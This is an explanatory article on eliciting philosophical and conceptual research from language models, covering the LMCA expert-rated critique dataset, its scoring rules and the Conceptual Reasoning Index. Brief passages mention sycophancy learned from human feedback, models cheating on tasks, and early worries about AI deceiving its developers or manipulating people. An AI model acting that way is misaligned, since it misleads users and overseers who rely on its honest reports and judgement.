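# Eliciting high-quality conceptual and philosophical research from AI systems

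## What conceptual research is and what eliciting it means

Conceptual research addresses questions that people can answer only by weighing arguments, because no experiment, measurement or formal proof will settle them. Philosophy is the main example, and parts of long-range forecasting and AI safety (the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm) raise similar questions. Researchers have begun trying to get such work from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They call this elicitation, which means getting a model to use an ability it already has, whether by prompting it, giving it tools, selecting among its drafts or training it further.

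Developers have had the most success with language models on tasks where they can easily check the answers. They have no answer key for conceptual questions, so it is unclear how much of what made models strong at programming and mathematics will carry over.

### Conceptual questions

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual if nobody can realistically check an answer against the ground truth, no method of resolving it is widely accepted, and people can still make progress on it by considering and debating arguments. Most questions in ethics qualify, as do questions about free will and consciousness. Whether the Riemann hypothesis is true does not qualify, because mathematicians agree on what would count as a proof, even though nobody knows the answer. Whether a certain chemical causes cancer doesn't qualify either,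 because it is an empirical question, even if the studies take a long time.

Many subjects mix the two. Cooper and colleagues give the example of social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Theorists write down axioms, which are conditions that a voting rule ought to meet, and ask whether any rule can meet them all. Whether the axioms are inconsistent is a mathematical question, but which properties a voting rule should have and whether an axiom captures what people mean by "fair" are conceptual questions. A model could plausibly do the mathematics in such a paper very well and the conceptual work badly, and a reader who checked only the proofs would miss the problem.

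Cooper and colleagues think people can judge conceptual work even when nobody can check its answers, because arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, especially when the judge sees what an argument responds to. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. Bob might object that in cases like the trolley problem, where a bystander can sacrifice one person to save several, most people's moral intuitions depend on more than the consequences, or that the theory breaks down when the amounts of well-being are infinite. Both objections are sensible if Alice has not dealt with them, but the one from infinity becomes nearly irrelevant if she has restricted her claim to finite cases. The objection from intuitions is more central to utilitarianism, while the objection from infinity is easier to make watertight. A reader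 can agree with these assessments without deciding whether utilitarianism is true.

The researchers admit that they can't give much theoretical justification for this premise. They point instead to the fact that philosophers have settled few of their large debates, yet both sides often agree on which arguments matter, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. That is real evidence, but it concerns famous arguments that philosophers have had decades to digest, unlike a new paragraph from a language model. The researchers built LMCA, a dataset of arguments with expert ratings, partly to test the premise on less familiar material. They also assume that judging arguments well helps people reach better conclusions. They support this by noting that people typically reach philosophical conclusions through arguments, but that doesn't show how often those conclusions are right.

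### Three kinds of domain

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith describes a similar category but takes a different approach to it. Carlsmith is a philosopher at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Alignment research is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems behave as people intend. He sorts domains according to how people evaluate the work done in them.

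In what he calls "number-go-up" domains, the evaluator has one clearly defined quantity to improve. His standard example is the error a model makes in predicting internet text, which should go down. Research on making AI more capable has many such quantities, and safety research has some too, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks.

Carlsmith uses "normal science" to mean fields like physics and biology, as well as mathematics. Evaluators in these fields ask fuzzier questions: whether an experiment was worth doing, whether a hypothesis fits the data, whether the mathematics is correct. Scientists still have a good record of agreeing on the answers, which Carlsmith credits to repeated experiments and formal methods. Evaluation is harder in fields that lack these. For example, neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments.

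Conceptual research is research that we can't adequately evaluate with experiments or formal methods. People judge it by thinking and arguing about it, without a later result to correct them. Carlsmith's paradigm cases are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. Whether work belongs in this category depends on how it can be evaluated, not on how much conceptual ingenuity it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics, so it counts as normal science.

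Whether research counts as conceptual also depends on when it has to be evaluated. A forecast about 2050 has a true answer, but someone judging the forecast now can't use it. Some early worries about AI systems deceiving their developers began as pure argument and became partly testable once models were capable enough to experiment on. For Carlsmith, research is conceptual to the extent that tests can't help before someone has to evaluate it. This fits well enough with the phrase "realistically accessible" in the definition by Cooper and colleagues, and the two accounts disagree about few cases.

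Carlsmith thinks humanity has a weak record of evaluating conceptual research. He believes philosophy, ethics and politics have made progress, but sees wide and persistent disagreement in all of them. Philosophers agree more about which work is good than about which answers are right. That helps, since getting good work from a model requires a standard of quality more than a list of truths, but Carlsmith still finds the remaining disagreement a reason for pessimism.

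In mathematics, by contrast, computers can sometimes check the results. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents results from its model Astra on long-standing open problems. Quartz (2026) reported that the company released them with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Much new mathematics still comes without such a check, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review. But mathematicians at least agree on what they are looking for.

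### How developers make and use a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units joined by connections. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the main stages of training. In pretraining, developers expose the network to billions or trillions of examples, much of it text from the internet, and the network gradually learns patterns that let it handle new text. The result is called a base model. Its training text presumably contains both excellent and terrible philosophy, as Cooper and colleagues point out, so pretraining doesn't ensure that the model will produce the excellent kind when asked a question.

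Developers then refine the base model in post-training. They may use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on chosen examples, or reinforcement learning, which rewards some of the model's outputs and penalises others. The source of the reward matters a great deal for conceptual work.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Developers can use it on any topic, including philosophy, but the model learns what raters like, which may include agreement, confidence or polish. The resulting habit of saying what suits the user is called sycophancy. Cooper and colleagues worried that such training could damage a model's philosophical judgement, and that safety training might make models reluctant to question widely accepted ideas. Their 2025 tests gave little sign of this overall, since newer and larger models generally judged arguments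 better than older and smaller ones.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the human rater with an automatic check. The model earns a reward for reaching the known answer to a mathematics problem, or for writing a program that passes a set of tests. Nobody has an automatic check for whether an objection to utilitarianism succeeds. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, attribute models' typical weakness on such questions to the dependence of training on plentiful data and reliable feedback.

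After training, a person uses the model by giving it a prompt. A few-shot prompt includes some worked examples of the task. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares models with and without this step on a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until ground and stays dry until drowned. The model without it answered "a sugar cube" and explained why that fitted. The reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them, and chose the coffee bean.

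Writing out more reasoning does not always improve a model's judgement. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues compared how well models with and without extended reasoning judged critiques of philosophical arguments. The differences were mostly small and went in both directions. Their best guess was that developers had trained this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it did not carry over to philosophy. The models they compared are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

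People can also use a large language model (LLM) to evaluate text, and a model used this way is called an LLM judge. Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe a set-up in which one model writes a new objection to a text that already has several expert-rated objections. A second model receives the scoring rules and the rated objections as examples, then scores the new one. Cooper and colleagues call these scores fairly accurate. Such a judge can score far more drafts than an expert has time to read, but it may have blind spots from its training, so someone has to compare its scores with human ones before relying on them.

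### Inability, poor elicitation and unrecognised work

A model that returns a shallow essay on free will may lack the ability to write a better one. It may instead have the ability but not use it, because the prompt or its training led it to write something else. Or it may have produced good work, in this draft or another, that no reader or judge picked out. Only the first problem calls for a more capable model. Carlsmith makes a similar division for alignment research, and he treats the difficulty of evaluating the work as one of the main reasons people might fail to elicit it from a model that could do it.

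An example from Cooper and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell inability from poor elicitation. Philosophers often hold that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is", that is, a moral conclusion from purely descriptive premises. One text in the dataset is a mock derivation. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought", but this is a mistake because the premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes. (A better objection is to the second premise, since calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs too.) On a scale from 0 to 1, three experts gave the mistaken critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave it 0.9.

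The model wrote in its reasoning that the premise describes a belief, but then ignored the point and praised the critique. The authors regard this as a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. They found that few-shot prompts make the reasoning more thorough and prevent some of these errors, but not all. If a better prompt removes an error, the model evidently had the ability already. Errors that persist are harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or nobody may have found the right prompt yet.

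Unrecognised work is even harder to study, because anyone who could point to an example would have recognised it. But the problem may have limits. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog argues that people can generally recognise better philosophy than they can produce. For example, it is easier to see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit was doing very good philosophy than to do philosophy at his level. This seems right, but readers of Parfit today also know what other philosophers thought of him, whereas a model's draft has no reputation to guide them.

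### Who wants such work, and why

Some philosophers want help with their own questions. Bentham's Bulldog notes that philosophy mostly needs no laboratory, so progress could be quick once AI systems were good enough at it. Bentham's Bulldog estimates, without giving a date, perhaps a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions, and argues that systems that fell short would probably still come closer than humans do.

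Safety researchers have a more urgent reason. They hope AI systems will help people understand and plan for the risks of advanced AI, and much of that work can't rely on experiments. This includes describing how a future system might go wrong, choosing an overall strategy, and making the case that a particular system is safe to use. Cooper and colleagues argue that a great deal depends on how early AI can do such work as well as human experts, relative to when it acquires dangerous abilities. They therefore want to improve models' conceptual reasoning selectively, ahead of other skills.

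People in the field disagree about how much conceptual work safety requires. Carlsmith reports that some think it is basically the only kind of alignment research that matters, and others think it is nearly irrelevant. He expects that people will need a good deal of it before they can safely build AI far more capable than humans. But he is cautiously optimistic that they can first use mostly experiments, without major conceptual advances, to build an AI that does alignment research as well as top human experts, and then use that AI to help with the rest. He also allows that conceptual research could be easier to automate than laboratory science, since it does not have to wait for experiments.

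In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith gives a further reason that concerns philosophy in particular, which he treats as narrower than conceptual research. Philosophers often take a familiar concept, propose an account of it, test the account against unusual cases, and revise the account or their intuitions until the two fit. AI systems will have to do something similar whenever they apply human concepts in unfamiliar situations. His main example is manipulation. People have only a rough idea of where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and a very capable AI could face choices about how to influence people that are too complicated to explain to them. It could not always ask for guidance, because how it phrased the question might determine the answer.

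Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to become capable of this kind of philosophy by default. He is more concerned about whether they will be disposed to do it in a way that humans would endorse, which he calls "just another elicitation problem". He says "human-like" rather than "correct" philosophy because some of these questions, especially in ethics, may have no objectively correct answer. Different people might also endorse different ways of extending the same concept, and Carlsmith leaves open whose way an AI should follow.

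## How experts rate philosophical arguments

To test whether a model reasons well about conceptual questions, researchers need examples whose quality people have already judged. Cooper and colleagues collected such examples in LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset of argumentative texts ("positions"), objections to those texts ("critiques"), and experts' ratings of the critiques.

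The design depends on people being able to judge arguments more easily than conclusions, especially when they see what an argument responds to. Cooper and colleagues add that one aspect of an argument, such as whether it attacks anything important, is sometimes easier to judge than the whole. LMCA allows a partial test of these claims, because some of its critiques have ratings from several people.

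### Gathering positions and critiques

The version in the 2025 paper has 951 rated critiques of 442 positions. Cooper and colleagues adapted 168 of the positions from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums, and wrote 27 themselves. Another 68 were written mainly by language models, 41 come from volunteers' philosophy coursework, and 28 come from other datasets, including transcripts of competitive debates. The topics include ethics, philosophy of mind, politics, AI safety and decision theory (the study of how to choose rationally). According to the post that announced the dataset, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, positions range from one line to many-page essays. When the post was published, only a small minority of the entries were about AI safety and decision theory, the fields the group cares about most.

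Language models wrote 478 of the critiques, about half. For some of these, the researchers generated a large number of critiques, scored them all with their best LLM judges, and picked out those where the judges' scores differed. This let them find hard cases without a person reading everything. They also added critiques that the best judges had rated highly, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly, and made the final selection by hand. The model-written critiques in LMCA are therefore not a representative sample of what models write, and probably include an unusual number that look better than they are.

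The raters do not see where a critique came from, although they could in some early rounds. A short position and critique take 5 to 15 minutes to rate on average, and some longer ones take more than half an hour. When two raters' scores are far apart, they discuss the case. A rater who had overlooked a point, such as a possible reading of the position, can then add a new rating with a note explaining the change. The researchers keep the original rating, so anyone using the data can see how much the discussion changed the scores.

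### The seven ratings

Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1, following a long set of written instructions.

Centrality measures how much the position would weaken if the claims that the critic attacks were false. It is 1 if the whole position depends on those claims, and 0 if the author could delete them without loss. Values in between are meant to be fairly exact. For example, suppose an author thinks that X and Y each have a 50% chance of being true, independently of each other, and that either would be enough to establish Z. The author should then give Z a 75% chance. If a critic showed that X was false, the chance of Z would fall to 50%. That is a loss of one third, so an attack on X alone has a centrality of about 1/3.

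Strength is how far the critic refutes those claims. A strength of 0.5 means a reader who had fully believed them should now believe them half as much. Multiplying strength by centrality gives the proportion of the position that the critic has refuted. For example, if half the position depends on a claim and the critic half refutes that claim, the critic has refuted a quarter of the position.

The difference between strength and centrality is clearest when a critic argues successfully against a claim the author never made. In one example from the instructions, the position is that an AI's ability to remember everything makes it potentially very dangerous. The critic replies that perfect memory doesn't necessarily make an agent dangerous, and describes a harmless agent that remembers a great deal. If this counterexample works, the critique has fairly high strength, but its centrality is very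 low because the author only said "potentially".

Only arguments about the question itself add to strength. Pointing out that most philosophers reject dualism (the view that the mind is not physical) adds nothing to the strength of a critique of it. A generic complaint that the author fails to justify the position adds roughly nothing, and sounding confident makes no difference. Failed arguments usually don't reduce the product of strength and centrality, so a critique with one good argument and many bad ones has the same product as the good argument alone. This makes sense if the aim is to measure how much the critique damages the position. It would be a strange way to measure the quality of the writing, which is why there are other ratings.

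Correctness is the proportion of the critique that is true, with more weight on the claims that matter most to it. A list of accurate but trivial corrections can score 1. Raters who aren't sure whether a claim is true enter their probability that it is. Clarity is how precisely a reader can work out the meaning after some effort, so a rigorous proof scores 1 even if it is hard to follow at first.

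Dead weight is the proportion of a critique that contributes nothing, so a lower score is better. A typical example is a critic's complaint that an author ignores the complexities of an issue, without naming any. Bad arguments and ordinary wordiness don't count as dead weight. The single-issue score records whether the critic sticks to one objection, and is more a description than a grade.

To set the overall score, raters multiply strength by centrality, then adjust for insight, precision, errors and padding. Good writing might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6. A complete refutation might get only 0.5 if the prose around it is confused and inaccurate.

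The instructions also settle some questions that reasonable readers could answer differently. Raters should read the position fairly literally. If the author claims only that one voting system is harder to manipulate than another, the objection that it elects more extreme candidates has a centrality of 0, because the author never called the system better overall. When a position is ambiguous, raters give extra weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. They also score every critique from the standpoint of someone who has not yet thought of any objections, so that they don't mark down a good objection for being familiar. Cooper and colleagues report agreement among raters who follow these conventions, and philosophers who haven't been trained in them would probably agree less.

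### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

A mock derivation shows how the ratings work. From the premises that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, it concludes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, and its author claims that both premises are purely descriptive.

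In the bad critique, the critic accepts that the argument is valid but objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". But someone who rejected morality altogether could accept that premise, since it is only about what Aunt Dahlia thinks. Three experts and Claude Opus 4 rated this critique as follows.

| Rating | Oesterheld | Cooper | Nguyen | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
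| Strength | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Clarity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Dead weight | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Single issue | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Overall | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

The model matched the experts exactly on four of the seven ratings. It saw that the critic was attacking the heart of the argument, clearly and without padding. It went wrong only on whether the objection was true and whether it worked, and the mistake then carried over into the overall score. That is a worrying pattern in a judge, since these are the two ratings that require following the argument. (Oesterheld's 0.20 for correctness may be credit for the critic's accurate remark that the argument is valid.)

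The good critique is that the second premise endorses Aunt Dahlia's moral beliefs along with all the others. All three experts gave this critique 1.00 for centrality, strength and correctness, and overall scores of 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00.

The experts agree almost perfectly here, but agreement is unusually easy in this example. Unlike most of philosophy, the position is short and nearly formal, and a reader can settle the dispute by working out what each premise means.

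### Turning ratings into a score

To score a model, Cooper and colleagues have it rate the same critiques and compare its ratings with a human's. The most obvious measure, the mean squared error, rewards cautious ratings. Suppose every human rating were either 0 or 1 and a model put 80% of critiques on the right side. Its error would be 0.20 if it answered only 0 or 1, but about 0.16 if it answered 0.17 or 0.83, even though it judged the critiques no better. In 2025 only a few leading models had a lower mean squared error than someone who gave every critique the dataset's average overall score, a little over 0.3.

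The researchers therefore use two other measures, and in both a lower number is better. The custom weighted loss compares all the ratings of a single critique. Writing Δ for the difference between the human's rating and the model's, and ignoring whether the difference is positive or negative, the formula is:

loss = 0.5 × Δ(overall) + 0.2 × Δ(centrality × strength) + 0.1 × Δ(clarity) + 0.1 × Δ(correctness) + 0.05 × Δ(dead weight) + 0.05 × Δ(single issue)

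The weights add up to 1, so the loss runs from 0 to 1. If the human rated clarity below 0.5, the formula changes to 0.5 × Δ(overall) + 0.5 × Δ(clarity), because someone who doesn't understand a critique can't judge its strength well.

Compared with Cooper's ratings of the bad Aunt Dahlia critique, Opus 4's overall score is off by 0.9, which adds 0.45 to the loss. The product of centrality and strength is also off by 0.9 and adds 0.18. Correctness is off by 1 and adds 0.10. The other ratings match, so the total is 0.73.

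The second measure, the weighted pairwise ranking error rate, uses only the overall scores and compares critiques of the same position. Take two critiques to which the human gave overall scores a and b, where a is higher than b. The model's loss on the pair is:

- 0 if it also rates the first critique higher
- a − b if it rates the second critique higher
- (a − b)/2 if it rates them equally

The researchers average the losses over all pairs for each position, then over positions. In their example, a human rates two critiques 0.45 and 0.43. A model that prefers the wrong one has a loss of 0.02, and a model that rates them equally has a loss of 0.01. (The paper's formula for ties uses half the difference between the model's two ratings, which is always zero in a tie, so it apparently should use the human's ratings.) Weighting errors by the size of the human's preference makes sense because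 a slight preference may be noise.

The two measures can produce very different results. Cooper gave the good Aunt Dahlia critique 1.00 and the bad one 0.00. A model that gave them 0.95 and 0.90 would have a pairwise loss of zero because it ranked them correctly, even though its score for the bad one was far too high. The order may be all someone needs to pick the best of several drafts, but they need the absolute scores to know whether any of the drafts is good. The pairwise measure also can't use positions with only one rated critique, which excludes 163 of the 442.

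People now quote a simpler score for LMCA. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes it as the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Pearson correlation measures how closely the relationship between two sets of numbers fits a straight line, so a model that rates everything 0.2 too high loses no points. This stops such calibration errors from lowering the score, but the score then doesn't show whether a model's absolute ratings are accurate, which matters to anyone who uses them. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues expect even an ideal judge to score about 85.

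### How closely the raters agreed

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the paper's version, and the researchers use other people's ratings mainly to check hers. Caspar Oesterheld rated 209 of the same critiques. Measured against Cooper's first ratings, his average custom weighted loss was 0.139, where lower means closer agreement. GPT-5, the best model they tested in 2025, had a loss of 0.208 on those critiques. Two other raters, Linh Chi Nguyen and Alexander Kastner, had losses of 0.151 and 0.159 on the critiques they shared with Cooper, and GPT-5's losses were again above 0.2. The other raters therefore agreed with Cooper more closely than GPT-5 did, although the gap is not enormous.

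These losses reflect both real differences of opinion and carelessness. To separate the two, the researchers chose a random set of 52 critiques of 19 positions. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner each rated all of them without seeing the others' scores. Lukas Gloor rated 43 and Lukas Finnveden 23. The raters then discussed their disagreements in two meetings totaling seven or eight hours, and also in writing. They were told not to change a score merely because others disagreed with it.

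Measured against the group's final average, the raters' average losses ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's loss against the same average was 0.169. This comparison is a little unfair to the model, because the final average includes the human raters' later opinions. Even with careful instructions, people who talk for eight hours may also converge for social reasons.

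Cooper's own figures are harder to explain that way, because she rechecked most of her ratings in this set before she saw anyone else's scores. Her loss against the eventual group average fell from 0.123 for her first ratings to 0.077 for the checked ones. She could consult the best LLM judges' ratings while checking, but she felt that they helped little compared with looking again. A good part of the initial disagreement therefore seems to have been error, which more time can fix.

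The raters settled the vast majority of their large disagreements, meaning that no two raters remained more than 0.3 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, which is still a noticeable difference. In one settled case, the raters agreed closely about the strength of a critique even though some accepted its conclusion and others rejected it. This is the most direct evidence for the claim that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, but it is only one case. The rubric has no score for whether a position is true, so the dataset can't show whether raters disagree more about conclusions than about arguments.

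Academic refereeing provides a little outside support. In the comments on Daily Nous' *The Questions a Referee Should Ask of the Paper They're Reviewing* (2023), a referee with the pseudonym East Coaster says they disagreed substantially with most of the papers they recommended for publication. But people's reports of their own fairness aren't strong evidence.

### Where disagreement remained

Three disagreements in the test stayed large. In one, the raters continued to find each other's readings of the texts implausible.

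Another involved an appeal to intuition. The position being criticised is that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, only their ability to use it, because only interference by others can make someone unfree. The critic asks the reader to imagine one person born without legs and another whose government removes their legs at birth. Both live under the same constraint, so the critic finds it odd to call the first free to walk and the second unfree. Cooper gave this critique an overall score of 0.35, while Kastner, Nguyen and Oesterheld gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. The argument's strength depends on whether the reader shares the intuition, and people's intuitions often match the conclusion they already favour.

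The third was about what Cooper and colleagues call a "priced in" objection, one that anyone holding the position would already know about and accept. The position is that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critic replies that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Perhaps the author overlooked this right, or perhaps anyone who proposes forced relocation has obviously decided to override it. The overall scores were 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70.

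Across the whole dataset, the researchers found that differences of interpretation caused many more disagreements than differences of intuition did. For example, raters could not agree on which claim was the main conclusion of a blog post by Oesterheld himself. In other cases they differed over how much to assume. One position in the dataset compares selecting a deaf embryo in fertility treatment to deafening a newborn baby. The critic replies that the deaf child would otherwise not exist, relying on the view that an act can wrong someone only if that particular person would otherwise be better off. Many people find that view attractive at first, but philosophers have raised serious objections to it. A rater who scores the critique by its initial appeal will give it a quite different score from one who considers how well it stands up to those objections.

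Cooper and colleagues think such cases support their claim about context, because raters would have less to guess if the position gave more background. That is plausible, but it is an explanation after the fact. A direct test would have people rate the same critique with and without the extra background.

The claim about separate aspects had less support. Raters often could not agree whether a critique was a strong attack on something minor or a weak attack on something major. A typical case is a critique of approval voting, in which voters may vote for as many candidates as they like. The position includes the claim that voters can express their preferences honestly without voting strategically. The critic describes Alice, who likes A and B almost equally and hates C. If C can't win, she has a reason to vote for A alone, so she has to think strategically. Cooper gave this critique a centrality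 of 0.50 and a strength of 0.67, while Finnveden gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are nearly equal, at 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave an overall score of 0.35. This ambiguity was so common that the researchers stopped trying to resolve it and now use only the product.

### Argument ratings in other fields

Researchers in computational linguistics have been collecting ratings of arguments for much longer, with less encouraging results. In *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 103 datasets and measured agreement in two that had ratings from different groups of people. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Three experts, who had developed the list of qualities they were rating, reached 0.443 for the overall quality of arguments from online debates.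 Students reached 0.233 and paid online workers 0.140. In the other dataset, the experts reached only 0.254.

Separate ratings did not help much there either. In both datasets, the experts agreed less on cogency (roughly, whether the premises are acceptable and support the conclusion) than on overall quality. *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality* likewise found agreement between reviewers of only about 0.4 for rigour and for significance, although 86% of their scores were at most one point apart on a six-point scale.

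These figures are not directly comparable with LMCA's ceiling of 85. Alpha and Pearson correlation are different statistics, and a high correlation is easier to get when many of the items are plainly bad, as many of LMCA's critiques are. The tasks also differ, since many of the older datasets consist of short arguments, while LMCA's raters judge how much a critique weakens a specific text.

The two groups also interpret disagreement differently. Romberg and colleagues think that several assessments of an argument can be valid at once, and want datasets to preserve these differences instead of averaging them. They accept that some of the variation is error but do not try to measure how much. The LMCA test gives some idea, because many large disagreements shrank after raters checked and discussed them. The older figures probably understate how well experts could agree with more time and clearer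 instructions. It is unclear how far this holds beyond one small group of raters.

### Few raters and a recognisable style

Only six people supplied the ratings in the 2025 version, and four of them co-wrote the paper. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results, particularly where intuitions matter. People who work together on the same questions probably share habits of thought that other philosophers don't. If so, their agreement would partly reflect those habits.

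Even wide agreement might not show that the ratings are right. In *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, Smith (2024) doubts that philosophical inquiry meets the conditions under which agreement is a reliable sign of truth, and concludes that agreement among philosophers on an answer is not by itself a reason to believe it. She is writing about answers to philosophical questions, and the quality of an argument may be easier to judge. But the worry applies to some extent to ratings too, especially for critiques that depend on intuition.

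Cooper re-examined the ratings on which she differed most from the strongest LLM judges. This is a sensible way to catch slips, but it misses slips that the models also made, and over time it could make the revised ratings more like the models' ratings than they should be. Keeping the first ratings limits the harm, because anyone can still score a model against them.

LMCA's most serious weakness for testing or training models is probably that a critique's style can reveal who wrote it. Most of the model-written critiques are weak, while the long ones the researchers wrote are almost always strong and have a distinct style. A model could therefore score well just by recognising who wrote each critique. The raters could often tell too, even though the source was hidden, and they might have rated text more harshly if it sounded like a chatbot.

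*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* examined critiques that experts had rated 0.1 or less. An open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones. The model may have overrated fluent, confident prose. The selection process could also explain the gap, since the dataset's creators had used LLM judges to choose many of the model-written critiques, including some that the judges had overrated. The experts may also have rated machine prose too harshly. Rewriting all the critiques in one style and having experts rate the new versions would help to distinguish these explanations.

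By August 2026 LMCA had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Cooper and colleagues report that Emery Cooper had rated all but 16 of the critiques. These totals mean that at least 782 critiques, more than half, have only one rating, so the expert average that models have to match on them is one person's opinion.

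## How well current models handle conceptual questions

LMCA is the largest part of the Conceptual Reasoning Index (CRI), a combined score that Cooper and colleagues introduced in August 2026. As of 10 August, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 out of 100, with a margin of error of about 2 points. The researchers estimate that a model could realistically score at most about 91. Leading models do far better than guessing, but they do much better on some parts of the index than on others.

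### The three tests in the index

LMCA, which tests how closely a model's ratings of critiques track the experts', makes up 60% of the index.

ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) makes up another 20%. It measures whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent with each other. For example, the researchers might ask a model how probable some claim A is, then ask a separate copy of the model how probable it is that A and B are both true. If the model is consistent, the second probability can't be higher than the first. Models generated close to 14,000 consistency constraints of 18 types, and an automated process checked them. The researchers then checked and approved 567 by hand, and only those count towards the index.

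Cooper and colleagues treat inconsistency as a reason not to trust a model's reasoning on those questions by default. That seems right, but consistency is much weaker evidence that the reasoning is trustworthy. A model would still be consistent if it gave an absurd claim a 90% chance of being true and gave that claim combined with another an 80% chance.

The remaining 20% comes from DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark), a set of multiple-choice questions on what Epoch AI describes as Newcomb-like problems, where an agent's decision is evidence about what similar agents, such as copies of itself, will do. Caspar Oesterheld wrote the vast majority of the questions. He and others had already published *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* in 2024.

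In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has put either $1 million or nothing in a closed box. An open box next to it contains $1,000. A player can take both boxes or only the closed one. The predictor put in the million only if she expected the player to leave the open box.

Causal decision theory ranks choices by what they would cause. The money is already in place, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed one. Evidential decision theory ranks choices by the payoff the player should expect given each choice. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, someone who takes only the closed box should expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while someone who takes both should expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking only the closed box.

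Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational, but they can agree on the arithmetic and on what each theory recommends. DTBench has 407 questions with an objectively correct answer, and only these count towards the index. Another 130 ask about a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, answered 98% of the 407 correctly, compared with 40% for random guessing.

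The scored part of DTBench is not strictly conceptual, since its questions have accessible answers. Models have nearly mastered this part of the index, which has an answer key, but the best scores on LMCA and ACCoRD are still well below their ceilings. We would expect this gap if models learn best where someone can check their answers, but the three tests differ too much in format to establish that.

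Each test is scaled so that random guessing scores 0. The ceiling of 91 is a weighted average of an estimated 85 for LMCA and 100 for each of the other tests (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). If Opus 5 did about as well as Fable 5 on decision theory, that test contributed a little over 19 of the model's 73.6 points. Opus 5's weighted average on the other two tests would then be about 68, against a ceiling of about 89.

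Cooper and colleagues did not publish a human score with the index. The estimate of 85 comes from agreement between LMCA's raters, and 100 on ACCoRD means perfect consistency, which few people would manage. Opus 5's score of 73.6 therefore doesn't show whether it is better or worse than a typical philosopher at these tasks.

### Trends and general capability

Cooper and colleagues first ranked models on LMCA in September 2025, using pairwise ranking error (lower is better). GPT-5 had the lowest error at 0.080, followed by o3-pro at 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090. Random ratings had an error of 0.173, so the best model still had nearly half the error of random ratings. Two small models, GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, did no better than random.

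Some models did much better on one measure than on another. Gemini 2.5 Flash was clearly better than GPT-4o at ordering critiques, with an error of 0.118 against 0.146. But GPT-4o had a slightly lower custom weighted loss, which compares the ratings themselves, at 0.365 against 0.375.

Scores on the CRI have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off by August 2026. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will start to saturate around August 2027, with the best models scoring too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. They are very unsure when ACCoRD will saturate.

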